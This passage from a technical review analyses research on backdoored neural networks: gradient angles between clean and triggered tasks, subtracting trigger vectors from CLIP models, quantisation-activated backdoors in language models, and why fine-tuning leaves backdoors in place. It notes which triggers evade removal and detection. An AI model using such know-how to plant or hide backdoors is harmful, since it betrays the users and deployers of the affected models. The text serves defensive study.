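Clean and triggered inputs differ, which makes their gradients harder to compare. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, examined this problem with models that predict the properties of drug molecules. For each pair of properties, they computed the cosine between the two loss gradients and the correlation between the properties in laboratory or clinical data. In one dataset, where all 27 side effects had labels for the same 1,427 compounds, the cosines closely followed the correlations across the 351 pairs (r = 0.94).

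They then split up the compounds so that the tasks shared fewer of them. They found that r stayed above 0.65 when overlap was above 40%. When overlap was below 30%, r was under 0.25, which they could not distinguish from noise.

Zhang and Cheng conclude from this that gradients computed on entirely separate samples carry no information about how two tasks are related. That is too strong as a general rule. Two large samples from the same source have nearly the same average gradient even if they share no items. Splitting 1,427 compounds produces small samples, so ordinary sampling noise could explain much of the drop. Zhang and Cheng acknowledge that the 30% threshold is empirical and that their model of the decline may fail when tasks use systematically different kinds of compound. Their warning matters most in that last case, because a cosine may then reflect the difference between the inputs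 instead of the relation between the tasks. The cosine can still be useful under good conditions, and in their data it predicted fairly well which pairs of tasks would benefit from joint training (r = 0.71).

A clean input is never also a triggered one, so by this definition their overlap is always zero. A tester can come close to full overlap by using the same prompts with and without the trigger. Even then the cosine mixes two effects. For a model with one output and half the squared error as its loss, the loss gradient on an input x with target y is

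(f(x) − y) J(x),

the error multiplied by the output gradient. The cosine between the two loss gradients is therefore the cosine between J(x) and J(x′), with its sign reversed if the errors have opposite signs. In the two-weight model the output gradients have a cosine of +0.71. The clean output starts too low and the triggered one too high, which turns it into −0.71.

In this simple case, the disagreement between the answers affects only the sign of the cosine, and its size depends on how similarly the model processes the two inputs. A cosine near zero may mean only that the trigger changes the processing a lot, in which case it would be near zero whatever answer the trigger called for. To check this, one can compute a third gradient on the triggered prompts paired with their normal answers. If that gradient points in a similar direction to the clean gradient and the gradient for the hidden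 answers doesn't, the difference comes from the answers.

### Angles in backdoored image models

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report the broadest measurements for backdoors. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image, with 14 kinds of backdoor that make the network assign triggered images to a class the attacker chose. They fed each network a random batch of 1,024 clean images and one of triggered images, averaged the loss gradient over each batch, and computed the angle between the two averages across all the weights. They did this after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and after 100.

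| Trigger | Angle at epoch 10 | Angle at epoch 100 | Cosine at epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 72.4° | 78.8° | 0.19 |
| Near-invisible generated noise (Lira) | 62.4° | 72.8° | 0.30 |
| Blended-in pattern (Blend) | 60.8° | 72.6° | 0.30 |
| Fence-like pattern (SIG) | 59.2° | 72.2° | 0.31 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 62.3° | 65.4° | 0.42 |
| Photo filter (Instagram) | 63.5° | 62.4° | 0.46 |
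| Reflection | 54.5° | 61.0° | 0.48 |
| Combination of ordinary features (Composite) | 40.0° | 43.0° | 0.73 |
| None (clean model) | 31.1° | 42.3° | 0.74 |

They report angles for 13 of the 14 attacks, and all are below 90° at both epochs, so by Yu and colleagues' definition none of these backdoors conflicts with the normal task. A small step along the clean gradient also improves the hidden task, at a relative rate given by the cosine of the angle. For the patch trigger, such a step reduces the triggered loss 19% as fast as a step of the same length along the triggered gradient. For the composite trigger, the figure is 73%.

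The measurements could have missed an early conflict. By epoch 10 every trigger already worked on at least 93% of images, so the hidden behaviour was mostly learned. In the two-weight model the gradients conflict from the first step.

### How close to perpendicular is 70°?

Zhang and colleagues describe most of these backdoors as orthogonal to the clean task, and treat an angle of about 70° as close enough in a deep network. They cite *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), in which Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained image networks on a series of tasks and compared the gradients at the end of each. The angles were closer to 90° in wider networks, but that trend doesn't justify a threshold of 70°. The cosine at 70° is still 0.34, whereas two random directions in ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, would have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero.

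Random directions are a poor baseline for trained networks. The clean model's row should provide a better one, but the paper doesn't explain what the triggered batch was for a model with no backdoor. If both batches contained ordinary images with their correct labels, the true angle would be 0° and the measured 42° would be sampling noise. A cosine of 0.74 would then mean that noise made up about a quarter of the squared length of each average gradient. Correcting the other rows for the same amount of noise would raise the patch trigger's cosine only from 0.19 to 0.26, but it would raise the composite trigger's from 0.73 to about 0.99, making the composite backdoor's gradient almost indistinguishable from the clean one.

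The second batch may instead have contained triggered images labelled with the attacker's class. If so, the row compares the normal task with a behaviour the model never learned, and it provides little evidence about noise.

The angle also depends heavily on the network. With the same patch trigger, it was 78.8° in a ResNet-18 with the usual ReLU activation function and 47.1° in one with a smoother function, Softplus. In small networks, it rose from 59.7° with four convolutional layers to 76.2° with eight. The backdoor worked on at least 99% of images in all of these networks, so an angle cutoff suited to one design would misclassify the same backdoor in another. The share of poisoned training images mattered much less. Raising it from 1% to 50% changed the angle by less than 3° for the patch, blended and warping triggers.

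There is a more basic difficulty with gradients taken late in training. Suppose a share p of the training examples are triggered. Training then minimises (1 − p)L_c + pL_b, where L_c and L_b are the average clean and triggered losses. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so

(1 − p) g_c = −p g_b.

At the end of training, the two gradients are either both zero or 180° apart. This is true of any two tasks, however compatible they are. In the two-weight model, both gradients are zero, so the angle between them is undefined.

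Angles of 43° to 79° therefore show that the networks had not reached such a minimum on the images measured, or that something else was also affecting the weights. A common penalty on large weights would do this, because the two gradients together would then have to balance the penalty. A network that already classifies an image correctly can usually lower its loss further by scaling up its scores, which makes it more confident. Clean and triggered images therefore both favour larger weights, which may explain some of the agreement in the table.

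An average gradient near the end of training is also unrepresentative because images that the network has learned well contribute almost nothing to it. The few images that the network still gets wrong can therefore determine the gradient's direction.

### Backdoors that networks learn first

Zhang and colleagues attribute the large angles to the order in which the network learns the two behaviours. In the run with the patch trigger, the attack success rate was already 100% at epoch 10, when clean accuracy was 71%. Clean accuracy reached 94% by epoch 100. They treat this as continual learning with two tasks, in which the network learns the hidden behaviour quickly and then the normal one slowly.

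To test the comparison, they trained another network in two stages, first for 10 epochs on the poisoned dataset and then for 100 on clean images alone. At the end, the backdoor still worked on every triggered image, and clean accuracy was 91%. This is good evidence that a patch backdoor can survive long clean training, but weaker evidence that ordinary backdoor training happens in two stages. By epoch 10, the network had already made nearly three-quarters of its eventual progress on clean images, measured from the 10% that guessing scores on ten classes.

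Their persistence theorem describes when a backdoor will survive. Let θ_b be the weights after the hidden behaviour has converged and θ_c the weights after the clean task has. Under the linear approximation, the output on a triggered input x′ becomes

f(x′; θ_c) = f(x′; θ_b) + J(x′)·(θ_c − θ_b).

If the weight change during the clean stage is perpendicular to J(x′), the last term is zero and the hidden response does not change. This is the zero-interference condition from the previous section with the two behaviours swapped.

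The theorem follows immediately from its assumption, so its usefulness depends on whether the assumption holds. The measured angles can't show whether it does, because they are angles between average loss gradients at a single setting of the weights. The assumption is about the output gradient of every triggered input and a weight change that builds up over about 90 epochs.

A second theorem does not assume that the gradients are perpendicular. It shows that, for squared-error loss, the loss on triggered inputs after clean training is at most twice its earlier value, plus twice the average squared change that clean training makes to the outputs on those inputs. Zhang and colleagues then bound that change by a quantity that shrinks as the output gradients of clean and triggered inputs get closer to perpendicular.

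This last step assumes that the matrix of clean output gradients is invertible, which undercuts the result. The clean gradients would then span the whole of weight space, so only a zero triggered gradient could be perpendicular to all of them. A bound of the same form holds without this assumption if we take the smallest weight change that fits the clean data, which is where gradient descent on a linear model ends up.

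The linear approximation is harder to defend here because it requires the weights to stay close to their starting values. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that when increasingly wide networks were trained on a sequence of tasks, their weights kept changing substantially, even in networks wider than people use in practice. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that wider networks forgot less, with average forgetting falling from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points on rotated digits as a small network grew from 32 to 2,048 units per layer. But in the 2023 experiments, most of the apparent improvement came from wide networks learning each task less accurately in the first place, so they had less to forget.

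Whether a backdoor persists is also a separate question from whether it leaves normal behaviour alone. If we train the two-weight model on its triggered input first and then on its clean input alone, the second stage moves the weights from (−½, −½) to (1, −½). This raises the triggered output from −1 to ½ and so removes the backdoor, even though the weights (1, −2) would have produced both behaviours. We therefore can't conclude from a backdoor fading under clean training that the two behaviours had to interfere.

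### Overlap can hide a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues argue that the backdoors that overlap most with normal behaviour are the hardest to deal with, although they should be the easiest if interference revealed backdoors. The extremes of their data support this argument. They tested four methods of removing backdoors by deleting neurons or retraining the network. Against the patch trigger, which had an angle of 79°, every method cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 4%. The composite trigger, at 43°, began with a success rate of 94%. It still worked on more than 90% of images after three of the methods, and on 52% after the fourth, SEAM, which is designed to make the network selectively forget the backdoor.

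Their explanation is that the angle is large when the backdoor has its own neurons. A defender can delete or retrain those neurons without damaging the rest of the network. A trigger made of ordinary features relies on neurons that the network also needs for clean images, so removing the backdoor is likely to reduce accuracy on those images.

Between these extremes, triggers with smaller angles do not consistently survive better. The warping and photo-filter triggers have fairly small angles, 65° and 62°, yet all four methods cut their success rates to below 4%. The generated-noise and fence-pattern triggers have larger angles, about 73° and 72°, but still worked on 60% and 79% of images after fine-pruning, which deletes neurons, and on 100% and 96% after NAD, which retrains the network to match a teacher. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between smaller angles and higher surviving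 success rates is about 0.8 for SEAM, but only 0.17 to 0.26 for the other three methods.

The detection results are also mixed. Three methods that try to reconstruct the trigger from the network all flagged the patch backdoor and missed the composite one, but they also missed a backdoor with an angle of 71°. SPECTRE, which looks for poisoned examples in the training data, found 80% of those used for the composite backdoor while wrongly flagging 6.6% of clean images.

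Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test of a weight scan. For each of three triggers, they trained 30 backdoored and 30 clean networks, then trained a classifier on the raw weights to tell the two kinds apart. The last two columns of the table give their results. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random backdoored network above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Linearity measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a straight-line relation fits the inputs and outputs of the neurons most involved in the backdoor.

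| Trigger | Angle at epoch 100 | Linearity | AUC of the weight scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blend | 72.6° | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Warping | 65.4° | 0.82 | 0.62 |

They attribute the differences to linearity, since the least linear backdoor was the hardest to detect. However, the patch and blended triggers have almost the same linearity but different AUCs. The angle does rank the three triggers in order of AUC, though with only three this could easily be chance. An AUC of 0.62 from 60 networks is also barely distinguishable from guessing. Still, the scan did best on the backdoor whose gradients overlapped least with the clean task. A scan of this kind may well be detecting how separate a backdoor is from the clean task, which is nearly the opposite of interference.

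Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, reached a compatible conclusion without using gradients. They treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. The distance between the normal task P and the backdoored one Q is

d(P, Q) = sup over h of (E_P[h] − E_Q[h]),

where h is any function that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average score under each distribution. This distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if a perfect judge could always tell which one a pair came from. It increases when triggered inputs are more common in the backdoored task or when their outputs differ more from the normal ones. In experiments with four image datasets and six detection methods, backdoors at a smaller distance were harder to detect.

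This distance describes what the model has to do, not how its weights do it. Two networks could perform the same backdoored task with very different weights. The distance is useful here because it links similarity to difficulty of detection without using Zhang and colleagues' angles, so the problems with those angles don't affect this link.

Neither study shows that a small angle causes a backdoor to resist removal. The composite trigger differs from a patch in many ways besides its angle. It uses ordinary image content, has no fixed pattern to reconstruct, and works slightly less often. Many of the tested defences look for something small and out of place, so a trigger that looks normal would defeat them regardless of its gradients.

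### Evidence from language models

These image networks learned the normal and hidden tasks together from scratch, but language-model backdoors usually start from a model that already behaves normally. If the model's clean loss is near its minimum, the gradient of that loss is close to zero and has no meaningful direction. The two gradients can then conflict only after training on triggered prompts has begun to disturb the model's answers to clean prompts.

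The two-weight model behaves this way if it starts from the clean solution (1, 0), where the clean gradient is zero and the triggered gradient is (2, 2). The first step lowers the shared weight, and the clean gradient then opposes the triggered one, with a cosine of −0.71. The conflict here results from interference that has already happened. Measuring its strength over the course of training could be more informative than measuring a single angle at the end.

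Few studies have directly measured the two gradients in language models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.20 between clean and triggered gradients for a plain trigger in a sentiment task. These gradients were taken with respect to the final layer's token embeddings, not the weights. A weight matrix's gradient also depends on its inputs, so two losses with similar gradients at the embeddings can still have weight gradients that point in unrelated directions.

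There is more evidence on the gradients of individual training examples. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for poisoned examples in fine-tuning data. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and it can be written as a sum of simple parts, each with a single direction and a size called a singular value. Zhao and colleagues divide the 16 largest singular values by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and compute the normalised entropy

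H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

The entropy H measures how evenly a gradient is spread across 16 parts. It is close to 0 if one part dominates and 1 if all 16 are the same size. H is computed for the gradient of the model's output matrix, which turns its internal signals into scores for each token. In Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, poisoned examples tended to have higher entropy than clean ones.

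A filter based on entropy caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four trigger types and four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Models trained on the remaining data never showed the hidden behaviour. The filter removed few clean examples from three of the datasets, but on WebQA only a little over half of the examples it removed were poisoned.

Zhao and colleagues explain the higher entropy by saying that a poisoned example has to preserve the normal task and also teach the response to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions. This would be a kind of conflict inside a single example. A simpler explanation also fits. For one example, the gradient of the output matrix is

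G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, pₜ is the model's predicted probabilities at token t, eₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the internal signal. Each token adds one simple part, and tokens that the model finds surprising add larger ones. In every attack the hidden behaviour was an extra phrase telling the reader to click a malicious link. Answers to factual questions are often only a few words long, so the added phrase would raise the entropy whether or not it conflicted with anything. Harmless examples with equally long and unexpected endings would separate the two explanations.

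The signal was also much weaker in the weights that LoRA fine-tuning changes. With an automatically chosen threshold, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.8% for the output matrix but 25.0% for the best of the LoRA adapter's matrices. Choosing the ideal threshold afterwards raised the adapter's score only to 66.6%. Poisoned examples can therefore be much harder to identify from the gradients of the weights that store the behaviour than from those of the output matrix.

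## Does the hidden behaviour have a direction of its own that can be subtracted?

Gradients describe how a model changes during training, but once training stops, the hidden behaviour exists only as part of the total weight change. One way to study it is to try subtracting it. If subtracting a single vector removes the hidden behaviour and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged, the two would seem to occupy separate directions in weight space. Since 2025 several groups have tried this, mostly on image models. It often works well, but it is less clear what that implies about interference.

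### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors to a model to give it new skills and subtracted them to take skills away. Researchers call the subtraction negation, and a positive scale α sets how much of the vector τ to subtract.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tests how selective negation is in CLIP models by subtracting the vectors for eight image tasks, one at a time. Each vector was subtracted at the scale that most reduced accuracy on that task while keeping ImageNet accuracy at about 95% of its original value. In the smallest model, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 48.4% to 24.0%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.7%. In the largest, the task average fell from 64.4% to 18.0%, and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.5%. Negation is therefore fairly selective, but even for harmless tasks it also lowers accuracy on images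 outside the task.

The same paper's disentanglement error, ξ, can count such side effects for a backdoor. For a clean task vector τ_c and a trigger vector τ_t, with scales α_c and α_t, it has two terms:

ξ(α_c, α_t) = E_clean[d(f(x; θ₀ + α_cτ_c), f(x; θ₀ + α_cτ_c + α_tτ_t))] + E_triggered[d(f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ₀ + α_cτ_c + α_tτ_t))].

Here θ₀ is the pre-trained model, E is an average over inputs, and d is 1 if two models predict different classes and 0 otherwise. The clean term is the share of clean inputs on which the trigger vector changes the predicted class, and the triggered term is the share of triggered inputs on which the clean vector changes it. The total ranges from 0 to 2 and can be plotted as a map over many pairs of scales.

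Since ξ compares models with each other and not with the right answers, a useless model can have an error of zero. Like clean accuracy, ξ also misses changes in the scores that leave the predicted class the same. This matters most for the triggered term, because a working backdoor sends every triggered image to the same class. If both models do that, the term is zero however much the scores have changed.

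### Subtracting a backdoor from CLIP

In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) applied negation to backdoors. They fine-tuned the image half of a small CLIP model on three datasets, poisoning 3% of the training images. Their triggers were a patch of random noise 16 pixels wide, faint noise over the whole image (80% image, 20% noise), and a subtle warp of the image.

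To estimate the trigger vector, they trained the backdoored weights θ_b further on 2,000 triggered images labelled with the attacker's class. The resulting weight change is the estimate τ̂_t, and the repaired model is θ_b − ατ̂_t. They chose α by grid search. The table gives averages over four runs. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares the loss in clean accuracy with the gain from fine-tuning the pre-trained model.

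| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Share of fine-tuning gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | Patch | 91.4% → 1.3% | 74.4% → 70.7% | 29% |
| SUN397 | Noise | 99.9% → 0.0% | 74.7% → 73.4% | 10% |
| SUN397 | Warp | 99.6% → 0.0% | 74.7% → 73.3% | 11% |
| CIFAR100 | Patch | 100.0% → 0.0% | 88.8% → 85.6% | 12% |
| CIFAR100 | Noise | 100.0% → 0.2% | 88.7% → 85.2% | 13% |
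| CIFAR100 | Warp | 99.7% → 0.0% | 88.7% → 87.6% | 4% |
| ImageNet | Patch | 93.6% → 2.0% | 67.2% → 63.9% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Noise | 99.9% → 0.0% | 67.5% → 66.1% | 18% |
| ImageNet | Warp | 99.9% → 0.0% | 67.6% → 65.8% | 23% |

The attack success rate fell by about 98% or more in every case. Across these and the larger experiments, the repaired models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method preserves what the model learned from the clean task, because most of a CLIP model's accuracy comes from pre-training and the clean task vector accounts only for the gain beyond that. Removing the patch backdoor from the ImageNet model lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, out of a gain of 7.7.

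They then backdoored both the image and text halves of CLIP models with 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of which carried a trigger. For the same three kinds of trigger, subtraction lowered the small model's clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points. A larger model lost only 0.5 to 0.7 points, and its attack success rates fell from at least 99.8% to below 0.2%. The smaller loss fits the finding that larger models have lower disentanglement error. Removing the BadCLIP backdoor, which uses a patch optimised against CLIP itself, lowered clean accuracy the most, by 4.8 points in the small model and 2.2 in the large one.

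Subtraction worked less well on other kinds of network. For a convolutional model with the patch trigger on SUN397, it lowered clean accuracy from 77.0% to 67.5%, and the backdoor still worked on 5% of images. In a transformer pre-trained without text, removing the noise or warp backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points.

### Moving a trigger vector to another model

If the trigger vector contains only the response to the trigger, subtracting it should also remove the same backdoor from other models. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from their ImageNet models and subtracted them from the CIFAR100 and SUN397 models. All the backdoors used the same trigger. The CIFAR100 backdoors also had the same target class as the ImageNet ones, "orange", while the SUN397 backdoors had a different target, "river".

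On CIFAR100, the borrowed vectors did almost as well as the model's own, removing more than 99% of the attack's success and keeping 95% to 98% of clean accuracy. Results on SUN397 varied by trigger. The warp vector kept 98.6% of clean accuracy and the patch vector 92.7%, but the noise vector kept only 84.1%, and the model still put 5% of triggered images in the attacker's class. The noise vector cut clean accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%. The pre-trained model had scored 61.5%, so this removed about nine-tenths of the scene-recognition accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

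The successes are good evidence that these vectors carry something general about the trigger. They also help to rule out the possibility that subtraction simply stops the model from ever answering "river". Training on 2,000 images with the same label teaches a model to give that label more often, so subtracting the change might have that effect. The attack success rate would then fall to zero, and the model would get only about one class in 397 wrong as a result. A vector that came from "orange" images can't suppress "river" in this way.

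A low attack success rate doesn't show that triggered images get their correct labels back. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) removed a direction from a model's activations rather than its weights. Attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, but only 64.7% of triggered images regained their correct labels, partly because the trigger distorts the image.

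### Why subtraction doesn't establish non-interference

Abdelraheem and colleagues explain their results by weight disentanglement and check this with ξ. For the check they need a clean task vector, which they define as whatever remains after subtraction:

τ̂_c = (θ_b − θ₀) − α\*τ̂_t,

where α\* is the scale that brings attack success to zero. Any vector at all can be split off from the total in this way, so the existence of the two parts is not a finding.

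The definition also makes half of the check circular. Adding τ̂_c to the pre-trained model gives θ_b − α\*τ̂_t, which is the repaired model, and adding both vectors gives θ_b. With both scales at 1, the clean term of ξ is therefore the share of clean images whose prediction changes when the backdoor is subtracted. This repeats the subtraction test, but counts changed predictions instead of lost accuracy. If accuracy falls by 3.75 points, as it did for the patch trigger on SUN397, at least 3.75% of predictions changed, and probably more, since some changes turn wrong answers into right ones or into other wrong ones.

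The triggered term adds a test of whether the trigger vector, when added to a pre-trained model that never had a backdoor, produces the same answers on triggered images as the full backdoored model. The maps have a large region of low error at the centre. Low error is expected where both scales are near zero, because all the models compared there are close to the pre-trained one, so the informative part of the map is around a scale of 1 for both vectors.

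The two-weight model shows how a vector can pass the subtraction test and still interfere. Suppose the class depends only on the sign of the output. The backdoored weights (1, −2) give +1 on the clean input (1, 0) and −1 on the triggered input (1, 1). Further training on the triggered input makes its output more negative by moving the weights along (−1, −1), so that is the estimated trigger vector. Subtracting it gives the weights (2, −1). The triggered output is now +1, so the backdoor is gone, and clean accuracy is still 100%. But the clean output has risen from 1 to 2, and the estimated vector is not (0, −2), the update that separates the two behaviours.

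Other ways of damaging a backdoor can also succeed, which makes it harder to argue that the subtracted direction is special. Abdelraheem and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the attacker's answer wrong on triggered images. One or two passes through the data could match subtraction, but clean accuracy often dropped sharply after that. Subtraction was much more stable, and its results barely changed when the scale α was up to 10% too large or too small. α therefore didn't need precise tuning, but tuning it did require triggered images or a reconstruction of the trigger.

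The lost clean accuracy doesn't prove interference either, because it could come from the hidden behaviour sharing weights with the normal one or from errors in the estimate τ̂_t. To tell these causes apart, one would need a second model trained the same way on the same data without the poison.

### Comparing a backdoored model with a clean one

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Backdoor Vectors*, again with CLIP image encoders. They define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. When they added this vector to the clean model at increasing scales, attack success rose sharply and clean accuracy stayed stable. This is better evidence of separation than subtraction alone, because the clean model was trained separately rather than produced by subtraction.

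They also measured how concentrated the vectors are, using Hoyer sparsity. For a vector v with n entries this is

H = (√n − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values and ‖v‖₂ is the vector's length. H is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same size. Ordinary task vectors scored 0.32 to 0.33 on three datasets, and so did backdoor vectors. A vector of random bell-curve noise would score about 0.20. These backdoors were therefore spread over the weights about as widely as an ordinary skill, and there was no small set of "backdoor weights" to find. Some of the spread may be noise from training, since two clean runs with different random seeds also differ nearly everywhere.

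They also measured the cosine between pairs of vectors. BadNets is an attack that uses a fixed patch, and BadMerging uses a patch optimised to exploit weaknesses already in the pre-trained model.

| Pair of vectors | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary task vectors, same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Two BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Two BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
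| One BadMerging, one BadNets | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Pawlak and colleagues conclude that BadMerging attacks share a common structure. That may well be right, but the baseline for these numbers is not always zero. Suppose two backdoor vectors come from subtracting the same clean model c from two backdoored models, b₁ and b₂. If the task vectors of all three models have the same length and the same cosine s with one another, then

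cos(b₁ − c, b₂ − c) = (1 − s) / (2 − 2s) = 0.5,

whatever s is. Sharing a clean model, or a backdoored one, is enough to produce a cosine of 0.5 with no common structure among the attacks. If the pairs share no model, the baseline is 0 and all the cosines in the table are impressive.

These cosines compare backdoor vectors with each other. The claim of interfering directions is about the angle between a backdoor vector and a clean task vector, which neither Pawlak and colleagues nor Abdelraheem and colleagues report among their main results. Abdelraheem and colleagues take their maps of ξ as evidence that the two vectors point in distinct directions, but ξ measures predictions, so it can't establish the angle between them.

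Even if someone measured the angle, it would be easy to misread. Under the same assumptions of equal lengths and a common cosine s, the cosine between b − c and c is

−√((1 − s)/2).

With s = 0.55, roughly the value in the table for two ordinary task vectors, this is −0.47. Subtracting one harmless fine-tuning from another would therefore give a vector that seems to oppose the clean task strongly. Its cosine with the fine-tuning that was not subtracted would be +0.47. Real opposition between hidden and normal behaviour would have to differ from these values.

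### Subtracting a borrowed backdoor from merged models

Pawlak and colleagues used the similarity between attacks as a defence. A defender who suspects an unknown backdoor trains a known one, triggered for example by a white square in the corner of an image, then computes its vector and subtracts it. They tested this on models made by averaging one backdoored model with nine clean ones. Against BadMerging on ImageNet100, the attack success rate fell from 84.0% to 66.8%, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. On CIFAR100, the attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 20.7%. Removing the shared component therefore weakens the attack but leaves most of it working.

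The same defence lowered accuracy much more in a harder setting. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) merged models for six image tasks, one of them backdoored. Subtracting the borrowed vector lowered average clean accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%, and the attack still worked 64.2% of the time. With LoRA versions of the models, subtraction cut attack success from 86.1% to 8.6%, but accuracy again fell by about 20 points.

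Zhu and colleagues blame the difficulty of separating the weights that serve the backdoor from those that serve the clean tasks, which would be evidence of interference if they are right. But the subtracted vector came from a different backdoor, and a poor estimate of the trigger vector would cause the same failure even if the true vector were perfectly separate from the clean tasks. Abdelraheem and colleagues knew the trigger and lost far less, so a poor estimate is at least as likely an explanation.

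Their alternative adds a vector instead of subtracting one. They train an extra "anti-backdoor" model and mix its task vector τ_a with the merged one, τ_m:

θ′ = θ₀ + (1 − α)τ_m + ατ_a.

To train it, they split the merged model's internal features into a part that predicts the correct class and a perpendicular part that doesn't. They then learn small changes to the input that disturb mainly the second part, as a trigger would, and train the extra model to classify the disturbed images correctly. The method relies on the observation that mixing the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same start roughly mixes their features too. The error is at most α(1 − α)λ‖δ‖²/2, where δ is the difference between the two models' weights and λ bounds the curvature. Like the errors of the linear approximation, this bound grows with the square of the size of the weight difference.

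This reduced attack success from 98.4% to 0.5%, and average clean accuracy from 63.6% to 58.7%. The average understates the side effect on some tasks. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR100 and SUN397, but it fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs.

### Backdoors that quantisation switches on

Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid, so that each weight takes 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. Some attackers train models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after this rounding. The condition for misbehaving then lies at least partly in the weights rather than the input. In image models, the attack needs both rounding and a trigger, but in the language models studied so far, rounding alone is enough.

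This case is useful for testing the idea of a malicious direction because the defender can compute the weight change exactly without knowing any trigger. The change is δ = Q(W) − W, where W is the original weights and Q(W) is the rounded weights. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) treat δ as a task vector. They replace W with W − αδ, choose α by checking accuracy, and then quantise the result.

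The correction works on small language models, though it sometimes lowers their general-knowledge scores. A backdoored Gemma-2B inserted the attacker's keyword into 92.9% of answers after 8-bit rounding, and into 0.07% after the correction, the same as at full precision. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 39.3% to 38.2%. With one of the 4-bit formats, the correction was just as effective, but MMLU fell from 38.9% to 31.9%. In a model that refused too many requests, the correction cut the refusal rate from 60.7% to 10.3%, compared with 2.4% at full precision. StarCoder-1B wrote secure code only 2.7% of the time after 8-bit rounding. The correction raised this to 77%, above the full-precision model's 49%, so it did more than undo the attack.

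Yang and colleagues argue that the direction of δ is what matters. As a control, they shuffled the vector's entries within each layer, which keeps its size but scrambles its direction. The shuffled vector suppressed the backdoor best at α ≈ 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the original.

A calculation suggests a simpler reading, in which the effect depends on how many roundings the subtraction reverses. The corrected weight W − αδ equals Q(W) − (1 + α)δ. When the defender quantises it again, it returns to the same grid point unless (1 + α)|δ| is more than half the grid spacing. If rounding errors are evenly spread, a share α/(1 + α) of the weights, or 23% at α = 0.3, moves to the grid point on the other side. The remaining 77% end up exactly where the attacker wanted them, so the deployed model is the malicious one with about a quarter of its roundings reversed. For a shuffled vector, the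 share of reversed roundings is α/4, which is 20% at α = 0.8. Both vectors thus seem to work best when they reverse about a fifth of the roundings, and the shuffled one only needs a larger scale to do it.

Results with random noise give some support to this reading. Noise nearly eliminated the keyword attack, reducing its rate to 2.7% after 8-bit rounding and 0.07% in both 4-bit formats. It was less reliable on image models, where the attack sometimes survived or clean accuracy collapsed. These backdoors appear to depend on a precise pattern of rounding that many disturbances can break, which makes them removable. But this is little evidence about whether backdoors with ordinary triggers have a direction of their own.

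### Why clean fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place

People who download a model usually fine-tune it on their own clean data, often with LoRA. This training should disturb the hidden behaviour if it strongly interferes with the normal one. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested such fine-tuning on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. They backdoored each model on one dataset, using either a rare word or a whole sentence as the trigger, and then fine-tuned it on a related clean dataset. After LoRA fine-tuning, the attacks still worked 84% to 100% of the time in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and dataset. After full fine-tuning, the rate ranged from 9% to 100%.

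They explain the survival with a threshold for a linear classifier with weights W + sΔW, where ΔW is the LoRA update and s its scale. The update can defeat the backdoor by supporting the correct answer so strongly that it outvotes the trigger. This happens once s exceeds

s\* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre/σ_Δ.

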